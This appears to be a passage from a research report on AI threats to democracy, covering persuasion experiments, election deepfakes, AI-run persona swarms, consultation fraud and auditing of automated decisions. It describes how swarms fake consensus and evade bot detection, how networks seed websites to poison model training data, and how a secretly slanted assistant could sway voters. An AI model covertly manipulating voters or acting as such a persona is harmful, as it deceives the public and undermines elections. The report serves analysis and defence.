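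Foreign rivals are probably the greatest obstacle to an autocracy becoming permanent in a single country. They can invade, shelter exiles, or show its people a better life. They also make the precautions against drift harder to maintain, since a state that bans new technology will fall behind one that doesn't. A world government would remove this pressure, and Caplan warns that people who want one to manage global dangers could help bring about something worse. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, largely accepts Caplan's argument but puts the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two at far below 50%, even if a world government already existed.

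Some rulers may not want to fix the future permanently. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they could never change themselves. But a ruler could keep the power to change those goals and deny it to everyone else. He might also aim for less at first, for example to stay safe for the rest of his life while AI changes the world very quickly, and make the system more permanent later.

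### Would past collapse rates still apply?

All the historical evidence comes from regimes that needed people to work, fight and govern. The V-Dem Institute credits most recent U-turns to combinations of courts, elections, united oppositions and protest, often with foreign support. If AI made all of these ineffective, past rates would be of little use in predicting how long a regime might last.

Removing only some causes of collapse would have a much smaller effect. Suppose a regime has a 5% yearly risk of collapse, made up of five independent causes that contribute about one percentage point each. If AI removed four of them, the regime's chance of lasting 50 years would rise from 8% to about 61%, but its chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be less than one in 10,000. A longer-lasting regime would be a disaster for the people it ruled, but lock-in would require that the regime also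 remove the last cause and that automation not add a new one.

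## AI persuasion and faked media in elections

Fair elections let a country remove a would-be autocrat before his hold on power is secure, so anyone who could manipulate elections with AI would weaken one of democracy's main defences. AI might affect an election in three ways. It can persuade some voters to change their vote. It can deceive voters about events, for example with a faked video of a candidate, or about voting itself, for example with a call giving the wrong polling date. It can also help politicians dismiss real evidence, because once voters know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake.

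Researchers have studied persuasion in large experiments, but mostly outside real campaigns. The evidence on deception comes mainly from recent elections, where it is hard to tell whether a fake changed anyone's vote.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, three studies with a combined sample of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models, and then rated it again. The models argued about 707 issues in total. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

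A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved average agreement by 11.8 percentage points compared with the control group, more than larger models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 did. Models told to rely on facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to each voter's personality and background added less than one point, although many people had feared that AI would persuade voters this way.

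A model's size also affected its persuasiveness less than its training did. The researchers estimate that a model built with ten times as much computing power would gain about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because of the further training OpenAI had given them. A small open model became as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o when a second model picked the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A propagandist may therefore not need exclusive access to the best AI systems, though such access might help a coup plotter a great deal.

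The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, fact-checks rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that makes 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

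Other experiments only partly support these findings. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailoring adds little. But they found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the same instruction to use facts and found no benefit on average. In their first experiment, it made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive. The evidence that chatbots can change opinions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular method of making them do so.

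### From policy opinions to candidates

Someone who changes her mind about the minimum wage may still vote for the same party. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), tested chatbots that argued for candidates in the 2024 United States presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Scientific American reports about 1,500 participants in Canada and about 2,100 in Poland.

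Americans who talked to a chatbot for the candidate they opposed moved two to four points towards that candidate on a 100-point scale. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the shift was weaker but still detectable a month later, and that few people changed how they planned to vote.

Even a few changed votes would matter in a close race. Among people assigned to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who said they would vote for Kamala Harris rose 2.1 points after the conversation. Support for Donald Trump rose 1.4 points among those assigned to the pro-Trump chatbot. Lin and colleagues also compared people assigned to opposing chatbots, which gives larger numbers because the gap includes both chatbots' effects. In the United States, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked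 to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding gaps for the four Canadian and Polish candidates ranged from 6.3 to 9.8 points. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris.

In the United States, the chatbots also increased the stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points among supporters of the candidate they promoted, without reducing it among the other candidate's supporters. Results on turnout in Canada and Poland were less consistent.

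Using facts again made chatbots more persuasive in some cases. The chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, normally shifted vote choice 7.2 points toward him, but only 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims even though the researchers had asked for fact-based arguments, so a campaign could spread falsehoods without meaning to.

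### Contests with human persuaders

In early 2025, AI was roughly as persuasive as a television advertisement. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were no more persuasive than videos made by people, including real campaign advertisements. AI that persuades only this well would mostly give campaigns another way to do what they already do.

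Newer models did better when Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the test with chatbots available in August 2025. The chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with about 6 for the advertisement. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers used the effect measured in their earlier study. People also spent several minutes with the chatbots, while the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds.

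Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave human persuaders a fairer chance. They had the same kind of text conversation as the AI, on the same British policy issues, and most could win prizes of up to £1,000. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how many more points the AI moved opinion than each group of human persuaders did.

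| Human persuaders | AI's advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 4.1 |

No debater or online worker had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average. The AI's main advantage was speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

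Estimates of how quickly the effect fades vary somewhat. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month, while in Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, 57% remained after five weeks. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A conversation held the week before an election could therefore matter far more than one held months earlier.

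Persuading people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive AI chat raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chat that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. A campaign might therefore get more from AI by mobilising its supporters than by converting its opponents. Signing a petition is much easier than voting, however, and none of these experiments measured actual votes.

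### From a paid survey to a campaign

Participants in these studies had agreed to discuss politics for pay. In the contest with human persuaders, they received about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. By contrast, a voter who gets a political text message can delete it immediately. Voters who would reply at length may also be unusual, for example because they are more interested in politics and have firmer loyalties.

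The conversations also included no one arguing for the other side. In a campaign, a voter who hears an argument for one candidate will probably hear the other side's reply from a friend or on the news, but most of the experiments measured opinions before that could happen. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, although an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain that way.

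Chen and colleagues' 2025 framework divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Using simulations that included the cost of reaching people, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But they thought traditional campaigns were much easier to expand, because a campaign can always buy more advertising time, while a chatbot's reach is limited by how many people want to argue with it. The main obstacle is getting voters' attention, and cheaper or more persuasive models do little to solve that.

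### An illustration: when a small shift decides an election

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign's chatbots reach 10% of voters, that 3% of those switch to its candidate, and that half the effect lasts until election day. The candidate's vote share then rises by 0.15 percentage points (0.10 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.0015), or 7,500 votes if five million people vote.

In a two-candidate race, each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so together the switches change the gap by 0.3 points. The chatbots change the outcome only if the candidate they promote would otherwise have lost by less than that. The next table shows the results under other assumptions.

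| Situation | Change in vote share | Deficit it could overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 10% reached, half the effect lasts | 0.15 points | 0.3 points |
| 10% reached many months early, 14% of the effect lasts | 0.04 points | 0.08 points |
| 50% reached, half the effect lasts | 0.75 points | 1.5 points |
| 10% reached, but a rival's equally good chatbots reach 8% | 0.03 points | 0.06 points |

Some elections are close enough for the first row to matter, but most are not. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. Poland's 2025 presidential runoff was considered very close, but its margin of about 1.8 points was more than even the third row could overturn.

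The last row shows how opposing campaigns could cancel each other out. If both sides reached equally many persuadable voters with equally good chatbots, neither would gain anything, but voters would receive twice as many messages. The campaigns would not cancel out if one side had better models, more money or fewer scruples, or if AI companies took sides. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 contest study that whoever controls the best models could decide which positions those models will argue for, even if every campaign can buy access.

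### Deepfakes and robocalls in 2024

In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters got calls in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite an estimate that the calls reached 25,000 people. The calls showed the faked caller ID of a local political figure, which made them more convincing. A New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, though a jury later acquitted him of the criminal charges.

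The fake Biden call was deception about voting itself, which can work without changing anyone's opinion. Such deception is most dangerous just before an election, when officials have little time to correct it. But a false message about voting has to reach the right people, and officials and journalists can warn everyone once they hear of it. The call drew so much attention partly because nobody repeated it on a similar scale in that campaign.

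In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed cases from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. This view fits two of the most damaging stories of the American campaign, the invented claim that immigrants were eating pets and the falsehoods about hurricane relief, neither of which depended on AI.

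Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, also found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results in 2024. This is good evidence that AI did not transform those elections, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, because a shift of a tenth of a percentage point would be almost impossible to detect in the results.

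### The 2026 midterms

AI-generated political advertising was rare in the United States in 2024 but common by 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 in spending on AI ads in the whole 2024 cycle, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). It estimated that spending for the 2026 midterms was at least $187 million, according to KMUW's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90% of that money supported Republican candidates.

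Lower cost is one reason for the growth. An advertising producer said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film could now cost about $200,000. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) describes uses ranging from lifelike fakes of famous politicians to crowd scenes and small visual improvements. The Wesleyan researchers relied on press reports and trained students to spot AI, so they probably missed many of the subtler cases.

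Some advertisements mixed real and invented material. One showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading out his old tweets and adding comments he had never made. Others were obvious fantasies, such as one showing a Trojan horse full of Democrats plotting to take over Michigan. *Generative Propaganda (2025)* offers an explanation for the fantasies: influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks.

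Only 27% of the 220 AI advertisements that the Wesleyan project had found by 11 October were labelled as such. No general federal law requires labels. Only about 30 states regulate deepfakes in campaign advertising, and some of those don't require labels either. Labels would help voters judge whether a scene really happened, but they may not make an argument less persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

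Nobody has published a measured effect of these advertisements on votes. Strategists from both parties told KMUW that the advertisements had not been memorable or pivotal, and many of the candidates the ads supported lost. Those losses are weak evidence that the ads had little effect, because the candidates might have lost by more without them, and a campaign that is already behind may be more willing to risk using a fake. To measure the effect, researchers would need something like choosing at random which districts saw the ads.

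The midterms were also a poor test of conversational AI, which was more persuasive in experiments than fixed messages. Most of the $187 million was spent on videos. Campaigns have reportedly begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, but advertising figures don't measure how well these work.

### Dismissing real evidence as fake

In August 2024 Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there and many had taken their own pictures. If a hidden camera recorded a minister taking a bribe, the same claim would be much harder to disprove, because the recording might be the only evidence. The minister would only need to create enough doubt to keep his supporters loyal.

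Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks general doubt may be a greater danger than belief in particular fakes. In The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*, she warns that people might dismiss real material as another deepfake and stop paying attention instead of looking for the truth. About 61% of Americans told a University of California, San Diego survey that they were concerned misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. But people can worry about deepfakes without rejecting real evidence, and moderate suspicion is healthy when convincing fakes are common.

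This effect could help politicians in office more than their challengers. Incumbents have more official misconduct to hide, and a leader who controls the police laboratory can have it declare a genuine recording false. Independent courts and trusted newspapers can still check where a recording came from and whether other evidence supports it, so the danger is greatest where the government has already weakened those institutions.

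### Are the fears overstated?

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) argue that the large effects many people predicted generative AI would have on the 2024 elections did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. Their explanation rests more on how people consume information and decide whom to trust than on the quality of the technology. A better fake will have little effect on someone who never sees it or already distrusts its source. For the same reasons, they argue, we should be sceptical about predictions for coming elections.

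The usual reply is that past elections are weak evidence about stronger models, and the experiments give it some support. Chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos in early 2025, but by 2026 they had beaten champion debaters. Evidence from the 2024 elections cannot show what these newer chatbots would do in a campaign that used them widely.

But Simon and Altay's main argument is about attention and trust, which greater persuasive power does not address. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade (2026)* predicts that even with widespread AI use, most people will see little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult. If that is right, even a much more persuasive model would reach few people during most of a campaign.

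The sceptics' argument would be weaker if voters sought election information from AI themselves. In an American survey reported in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. About twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary, though only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Campaign groups on the left and right now study what chatbots say about candidates and how to change it.

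A voter who asks a chatbot for advice has already given it her attention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of voters consulted the same slanted assistant just before an election and 3% of them switched from the rival to the favoured candidate. That candidate would gain 0.6 points of vote share, enough to erase a deficit of 1.2 points. The rival campaign could not easily counter this, because it would not control the assistant. The slant might come from the company that made the model, a government that controlled the company, or someone who had secretly made the model serve their interests. Competition between companies would limit the damage, since voters who used other assistants would get different advice and journalists could compare the answers, but a government could remove this check by allowing only one approved assistant.

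The two sides of this debate therefore disagree less than they seem to. Simon and Altay give the better account of elections so far, and of fakes that have to compete for attention. Their argument is less reassuring about AI assistants that people already use and trust, particularly in a country where one government or company controls them.

### How far up the severity scale?

The MIT scale rates election interference and widespread misinformation as minor harm, or level 2. The New Hampshire calls and the deceptive advertisements of 2026 fit this level, though some cases may belong at level 1. AI could plausibly raise the harm to level 3, which includes systematic voter suppression, if someone used it to send false voting instructions to millions of people in selected areas at every election. Calls like the fake Biden ones are cheap enough to make this possible, but a campaign on this scale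 would be hard to hide and fairly easy to counter if election officials were independent.

AI manipulation might put an aspiring autocrat in office in a very close election, but he would still face courts, a legislature and another election. To reach level 4, an authoritarian takeover, he would have to disable those checks, perhaps by the methods other elected leaders have used. AI persuasion could then help him again, by making his attacks on judges popular or his crimes easy to deny.

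A government could also use the fear of manipulation as a pretext for overturning an election. A leader who had lost could blame AI-generated material and have loyal judges annul the result. Unlike Romania, which held a new vote in 2025, the leader might never hold one. This could work even if the AI-generated material had persuaded no one or did not exist, but the leader would need control of the courts.

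## Fake public opinion and overloaded institutions

Between elections, politicians and officials judge what people want from letters, public consultations, the news and online debate. AI could distort that judgment in two ways. It can pose as many different people who all seem to hold the same opinion, or it can help real people send more than any office has time to read. Better fraud detection would help against the fake people, but not with the volume of messages from real people, who have every right to write.

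### How AI swarms could fake agreement

An AI swarm is a group of AI-run personas that coordinate and adapt while posing as independent people. Older networks of automated accounts mostly copied the same slogans on a fixed schedule, so they were fairly easy to spot. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that AI removes this weakness because each persona would have its own identity, memory and writing style, while all of them worked towards one goal with very little human supervision.

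A swarm would map a social network to find communities worth joining and learn what their members believe. Its personas would then join those communities, pick up the local slang and win followers. They would test many versions of a message, keep the ones that got the most replies and likes, and share them with each other. The same opinion might then appear in a parents' group, a football forum and a church page, apparently from people with nothing in common. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree.

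People reasonably treat agreement as evidence, since a view that fifty strangers reach separately counts for more than one person's opinion. Fifty personas run by one operator represent only that operator's opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 people in a forum each post once a day and 20% of them support a proposal. If 300 personas join and each posts in favour three times a day, 60% of all posts will support it ((180 + 900) / 1,800 = 0.6), even though three quarters of the accounts belong to real people and most of those people don't support the proposal.

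Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, warn that journalists, election monitors and policymakers in African countries may mistake a fake online consensus for national opinion. Only 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, but this minority includes many of the civil servants, teachers and religious leaders whose posts feed radio talk shows. Low internet use also offers some protection, because a false claim has to get past radio presenters and neighbours before it reaches people who are offline.

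### Harassment, training data and distrust

An operator could also use a swarm to harass a journalist, judge or whistleblower. Thousands of personas would send abuse tailored to the target and change tactics based on the target's reactions. The abuse would look like spontaneous public anger, and the target might leave public life before anyone discovered it was fake. This could do serious damage without persuading the public of anything.

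False stories might also reach people through chatbots. Large language models (LLMs) learn from text on the web, so someone who fills the web with a false story may get future models to repeat it, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda already seems to be trying this. It publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that are hard to use and get few human visitors, which suggests that the sites exist mainly for the programs that collect training data. It is less clear how much this changes chatbots' answers, because developers can filter the data they collect.

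Once people know that machines write much of what they read online, they may stop trusting strangers. Kevin Leyton-Brown, one of the *Science* article's 22 authors, says in UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) that this could empower celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to get through. Opponents could also accuse real activists of being bots. But Schroeder and colleagues count a return to professional journalism as a possible gain.

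The most serious harm they describe would come from distrust of institutions. A swarm could spread doubts about courts, statistics offices or the election commission until the public would accept "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election. As with annulling a result by blaming AI-generated material, this would work only if the courts could not stop the leader. In that case, the leader might not need a swarm.

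### What researchers have observed

In mid-2023, researchers found more than a thousand AI-run accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams on Twitter (now X). Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), written by one of the researchers, explains that the accounts held realistic conversations with each other and with people, which tricked the platform into showing their posts more widely. Bot-detection software couldn't tell them from human users. The researchers noticed them only because some had posted ChatGPT's refusals to answer, so more careful operators would probably have escaped detection.

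Political operators have since automated more of the work. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found groups linked to Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents to create accounts and post with limited human input. This is close to a swarm, but a swarm must also adapt to people's reactions. In October, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms working at scale, and they expect teams of people and AI to come first.

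| Step | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI-run accounts that talk to each other and to real users | Observed |
| AI agents that create and run political accounts with little human help | Observed, according to press reports |
| Websites apparently built to influence AI training data | Observed, with uncertain effects on models |
| Swarms that shift a community's beliefs | Simulated |
| Swarm harassment that drives people out of public life | Argued |
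| Doubts spread by swarms that lead to emergency rule | Argued |

The simulations show how a campaign could be organised, but they are weak evidence about its effect. In *IO Factory*, Schroeder (2026) ran campaigns with up to 100,000 agents on an artificial platform and measured how the simulated population's beliefs changed. Schroeder set the rules for how those beliefs could change, and real people may be more stubborn.

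An Iranian operation that OpenAI disrupted in October 2026 suggests that many fake voices can achieve less than a few well-placed ones. The operation used seven invented journalists to get nearly 100 articles into online publications, while its large numbers of social media comments received little engagement, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. OpenAI put the articles at level 4 and the comments at level 2 on a six-level scale of how far a campaign spreads.

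The other operation, which was Russian, reached level 5. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operatives said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events featuring a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A member of the European Parliament responded to a Polish news story about one event. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and they did not need a swarm to carry out the hoax.

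### Real letters, and too many of them

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop with three stages. Citizens send in votes, complaints and comments (input), officials and legislators turn these into decisions (processing), and the government announces its decisions and reasons (feedback). Citizens then use this feedback to decide what to ask for next. AI can disrupt this loop through fake accounts, but it can also do so when every message is honest.

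Writing to the government used to take effort, which kept the number of letters manageable and showed that the sender cared. Chatbots remove most of that effort, but officials still have to read the letters. In Britain, a caseworker for a Labour MP estimates that half of the office's emails now involve AI. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) cites the head of an association of council lawyers, who says complaints to local councils have grown from about two pages to roughly 20. Many cite laws from other countries or cases that don't exist. At two minutes a page, reading one complaint now takes 40 minutes instead of four, plus the time needed to look up the cases.

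Checking a claim can take much longer than fabricating it. A chatbot can invent a court ruling in seconds, while a lawyer may need half an hour to establish that it doesn't exist. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that the same imbalance will overwhelm journalists, letting false stories spread long before anyone can correct them. Honest material adds to the load too, because someone has to check it to know it is honest.

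The British evidence is mostly the impressions of staff, who use a letter's length, bullet points and stock phrases to guess whether AI wrote it. Official counts show smaller changes. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than the previous record. New employment tribunal claims by individuals rose 28% in a year, though AI may not be the only reason. A US transport department adviser describes a much larger increase in FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, saying that calls for information or bids used to attract perhaps 10 responses and now attract 500.

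### Fake responses to consultations

Automated fraud has already reached public consultations. When the British government asked in October 2023 about restricting tobacco and vaping, it received 118,756 responses, but machines had generated 90,835 of them. All but two of the machine-generated responses chose the same answer opposing restrictions on disposable vapes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*. Officials removed them after noticing that they came from a small cluster of internet addresses and repeated the same wording. Almost 80% of the remaining responses supported restrictions, but support would have appeared to be roughly 19% if the fake responses had been counted.

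The officials succeeded because the fraud was clumsy. In an earlier American experiment, a student submitted AI-written comments on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. These comments made up half of the roughly 1,000 received. SoylentNews' *AI-Powered Text From This Program Could Fool the Government* reports that people could not tell them from the real ones.

A case in California may have had a worse outcome. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board voted 7 to 5 to reject rules phasing out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered campaigning platform. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and most of those who replied said they had sent nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*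 (2026). But Planning Magazine says only that AI may have helped generate the comments, and nobody has established that they changed a vote. Putting real people's names on letters without their consent is also an old tactic that doesn't require AI.

### An illustration: one million lawful comments

A regulator might have enough staff to read 10,000 comments on a proposed rule but receive one million, all lawful, well written and different from one another. American agencies have coped with more. The Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026). Many came from mass campaigns that used nearly identical text, so software could group them, but AI can make every comment different.

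The regulator could read a random sample of 10,000. This would be enough to estimate the share of comments opposing the rule to within about one percentage point, but it would miss most of the unusual arguments. Spangher and colleagues studied 42.3 million American comments and found that provisions that attracted any comments typically attracted only two. If two of the million comments point out a flaw, there is a 98% chance that a 1% sample includes neither (0.99² ≈ 0.98). Such comments can affect the final rule. Agencies took wording directly from about 11% of comments on the provisions they changed and 26% of those related to provisions they added.

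Identity checks would help only if a few people had sent most of the comments. If 1,000 people had sent 990,000 comments and another 10,000 people had sent one each, a limit of one per person would leave 11,000, and the staff could read almost all of them. If a million people had sent one each, the limit would remove none. Either way, the regulator would lose comments from people without suitable documents and from employees afraid to criticise their company under their own names.

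An AI summary could cover all one million comments, but its contents would depend on the model. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same 1,260 comments about a food aid rule. Each correctly judged whether a comment supported or opposed the rule about 93% to 96% of the time. At 95% accuracy, a model would still misjudge 50,000 of the million. The models agreed much less about what people were arguing. One found 137 themes on average and another found 237, although some of the difference probably comes from using different names for the same idea.

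A fixed list of 17 categories made the models look more consistent, but the researchers concluded that the list hid the models' disagreements instead of resolving them. An official who reads only the summary would not know which arguments the model had merged or left out.

| Method | What it does well | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a random sample | Estimates how common each view is among the comments | Most arguments that only a few people make |
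| Identity checks with a limit of one each | Removes fake and repeat senders | People who cannot or will not identify themselves |
| AI summary of everything | Covers every comment | Arguments that the model misreads, merges or omits |

The best plan probably combines sampling and AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to group comments by issue, and counting near-identical comments as a sign of public interest but not as separate pieces of evidence. With 2,000 groups, staff could read three comments from each and spend their remaining 4,000 readings on comments that fit no group or that different models put in different groups. Staff would then find many of the rare arguments, but would still depend on software to flag them.

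None of these methods measures public opinion, because people choose whether to comment. A regulator that wants to know what the public thinks would do better to survey a random sample of citizens and use the comments to find arguments it missed.

### Decisions too numerous or opaque to audit

AI could also break the loop after officials receive people's views. If a human official denies someone a benefit, a court can question the official about why, but an AI system's written reasons may not be the real ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that a system may make millions of decisions, too many for people to review, and that trade secrecy may keep auditors from examining it. They think oversight could cope with any one of these problems but not with all three together.

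A random audit would catch some failures. Suppose a system decides a million claims, 2% of them wrongly, and auditors check 1,000. They would find about 20 mistakes, enough to reveal that something was wrong, but the other 19,980 people would still have to discover the mistakes in their own cases and appeal. If a fault affected only 200 people, such as everyone with an unusual kind of pension, the audit would miss it 82% of the time (0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82).

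To make audits easier, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want agencies to record the information, model version and sources behind every decision. Auditors could then change one detail, such as the claimant's age, and see whether the decision changed. This is more reliable than using the model's own explanation. It would also help auditors look for rare faults without waiting for a random check to find one.

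### Governments that adopt a supplier's values

AI companies decide which requests their models refuse and how the models discuss disputed subjects. A government that uses a model to draft policy or answer citizens adopts these choices, often without debating them. This can be a problem even when the model works as its developer intended. The Pentagon noticed Anthropic's restrictions and fought them, but a small country with few AI specialists might not notice a supplier's defaults or have the means to change them.

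Some experiments suggest that models' defaults matter. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that when a model rewrote people's posts to improve them, it shifted their stance on every topic tested, usually towards support. Models from different families had largely similar biases, which makes buying from several suppliers, a common remedy, less effective. Different instructions could change the bias, however, and a more conservative prompt weakened or even reversed it on abortion.

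AI-written comments on proposed American rules also missed much of what people say. Only about 5% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's, and the models' claims seldom drew on personal experience. But Spangher and colleagues had asked the models how a rule should change, so a citizen who told a chatbot to oppose the rule would presumably get a more critical comment. The bigger risk is that a government consults a model instead of its citizens and takes the model's mild suggestions as a sign that few people object.

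Governments can change the defaults of open-weight models themselves, if they can get the chips and agree on which values to use. Another option is to train models on principles supplied by the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, 2024) describes one such model, which showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on a developer's principles and performed equally well on language and mathematics. This shows that public input is technically practical, but a country would still have to decide whom to ask and how to settle their disagreements.

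### How to test for information ecosystem collapse

People who fear the combined effect of these problems sometimes warn of "information ecosystem collapse". That warning is hard to test if "collapse" only means a lot of false content. A more useful definition would be a lasting condition in which most citizens can no longer tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and journalists and public bodies can no longer get well-established facts widely accepted.

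Researchers could test the first part by showing a random sample of citizens recent news reports, half true and half false, along with their sources. The important figure is the share of true reports that people believe minus the share of false reports they believe. The numbers in the table are invented.

| State of the public | True reports believed | False reports believed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
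| Fairly well informed | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Suspicious but discerning | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Gullible | 70% | 70% | None |
| Cynical | 10% | 10% | None |

The cynical public believes very few false reports, so a survey that counted only false beliefs would miss the collapse. Falling trust alone does not show a collapse, because the suspicious public in the second row can still tell good sources from bad. To test the second part of the definition, researchers could check how many supporters of a losing party accept a properly audited election result a month later. A country would meet the definition if most people showed no gap for two years in a row and large groups kept rejecting audited results.

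Choosing the reports would be controversial, so researchers should use factual claims that experts from opposing parties agree on. Even a clear collapse would not prove that AI caused it, since politicians and television channels can mislead people without AI. Comparing places or age groups that use AI to different degrees would help, but these would also differ in other ways.

### Scarce attention, and AI that helps

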